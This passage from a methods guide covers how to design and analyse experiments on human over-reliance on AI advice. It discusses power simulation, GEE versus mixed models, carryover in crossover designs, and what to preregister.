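Tests of how the order of errors interacted with box placement had about 12,900 degrees of freedom, because all groups saw the same images. But the model used a single order effect for all images of a given type. Allowing the effect to vary between images would have made those tests more conservative. The reported primacy effect came from just eight difficult images with misplaced boxes. It is good evidence of how other people would respond to those images, but weaker evidence of how they would respond to different ones.

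### Estimating power by simulation

Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, point out that most power formulas don't cover studies in which a sample of people responds to a sample of items. Researchers can simulate the study instead:

1. Choose plausible values for the effect, the rates of following advice, and the variation between people and items.
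2. Generate random answers from imaginary participants, using the planned error schedule and expected exclusions.
3. Fit the planned model and record whether the main comparison is significant.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more. The share of significant results is the power.

Running the simulation with no true effect is also worthwhile. If more than about 5% of the results are significant, the planned analysis is too lenient, perhaps because it ignores differences between items.

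A rough calculation shows what such a simulation can reveal. Suppose that an explanation lowers over-reliance by 10 points on average, and that two groups of 100 people see the same four wrong items. Let the effect vary between items with a standard deviation of 10 points, and over-reliance vary between people with a standard deviation of 15. The variance of the estimated difference is then roughly:

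100/4 + 2 × 225/100 + 2 × 1,850/(100 × 4) = 38.8

The three terms reflect variation between items, variation between people, and chance. With four wrong items and 100 people per group, the standard error is 6.2 points and the power is about 36%. Increasing each group to 1,000 people raises the power only to about 50%. Keeping 100 people per group but using 16 wrong items raises it to about 79%. The estimates for four items are optimistic, because a real analysis would have to estimate the variation between items from only those four.

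Pesenti and colleagues estimated by simulation that 330 people and 40 images would give 82% power to detect a small-to-medium effect. Baer and colleagues used a formula, which was reasonable because they analysed one score per person. They assumed a standard deviation of 17.3 points and expected 80% power to detect a difference of 8.6 points. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, the standard deviation was 23.7. With the variation they found, the comparison between 85% and 100% correct heatmaps had 80% power only for differences of about 10 points or more. Researchers should therefore run simulations with several plausible levels of variation.

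General rules about sample size are a poor guide for experiments on AI advice. Brysbaert and Stevens recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, such as 40 people responding to 40 items each. In an advice experiment where one in five recommendations is wrong, only 320 of 1,600 observations would involve wrong advice. *Power Contours* describes simulations in which researchers could use fewer participants and more trials with almost no loss of power. But most of its example datasets repeat identical stimuli, whereas each planted error is different.

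### Generalised estimating equations

Generalised estimating equations (GEE) are an alternative to the mixed model. They estimate the average response across a population and adjust the standard errors for the correlation between answers from the same person. Baltay and colleagues used GEE for the knee X-rays, with the working assumption that any two answers from the same student were equally correlated. With enough participants, the standard errors can be valid even if that assumption is wrong.

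GEE and mixed models estimate slightly different effects. Suppose an explanation doubles the odds of a right answer for each of two people, so that one improves from 20% to 33% and the other from 80% to 89%. Their average rises from 50% to 61%, an odds ratio of only 1.57. A mixed model estimates the ratio of 2 for each person, and GEE estimates the 1.57 for the population. Odds ratios from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable. A hospital planning for its whole staff may prefer the GEE estimate.

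Standard GEE groups answers by participant only, so it doesn't account for the choice of items. For experiments with few wrong items, the mixed model is usually better.

### Why a carryover test proves little

Unequal carryover biases a crossover, and a test for it can easily miss carryover that matters. Researchers often ignore carryover anyway when the test result is non-significant. Baltay and colleagues found no detectable carryover among their 51 students (p = .554), but their test could have missed it.

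Suppose 50 people complete a crossover, their scores in each block have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each person's two scores correlate at 0.5. The standard error is 1.4 points for the difference between explanations, but 4.9 for the difference in carryover. A true carryover difference of 6 points would bias the main estimate by half that amount, or 3 points, about twice that estimate's standard error. The carryover test would detect a difference of that size only about 23% of the time.

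Using the test result to choose whether to analyse both blocks or only the first is worse still. Senn, in *Viewpoint*, uses a simple simulation to explain why this two-stage procedure is unacceptable. Peter Freeman exposed its flaws in 1989, but Senn notes that researchers still use it more than 30 years later.

Researchers can claim that carryover is negligible only if they can rule out an amount large enough to matter. Baer and colleagues applied this standard to heatmap quality, with a margin of 10 points. Neither reducing correctness from 100% to 85% nor reducing it from 70% to 55% significantly changed prediction accuracy, but they could rule out a drop of 10 points or more only for the second reduction. With 50 people, the confidence interval for carryover will usually be too wide to rule out an amount that matters.

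### What to register in advance

Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting data, so that readers can tell planned analyses from ones chosen after seeing the results. Three decisions are especially important to preregister in these experiments.

The first choice is whom and what to exclude. The unregistered knee X-ray study had no attention check. When the researchers left out the 479 unaided answers given in under three seconds, the odds ratio for AI help rose from 1.23 to 1.33, with answers scored against the repository labels. The quick answers were disproportionately on easy X-rays, so removing them made unaided students look worse. The researchers reported this only as a check, but someone free to choose the exclusion rule afterwards could have picked the one that showed the larger benefit.

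The error schedule should specify which items have wrong advice, where they appear, which participants see them and when the experimenter may drop an item. If people follow the wrong advice on four items 20%, 40%, 50% and 70% of the time, over-reliance averages 45%. Dropping the 70% item as "unfair" lowers the average to 37%.

The analysis plan should name one primary comparison, including the outcome, the denominator, the model and whether the test is one-sided. Mishra and colleagues registered a one-sided prediction that explanations would improve accuracy, and found p = .025. A two-sided test would have given about .05, so readers need to know that the researchers chose the direction beforehand. To test whether an explanation helps people recognise wrong advice, an experimenter should register the interaction between explanation and advice correctness in the agreement model, rather than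 accuracy, as the primary comparison. The experimenter should then choose the number of wrong items by simulating the power to detect that interaction.
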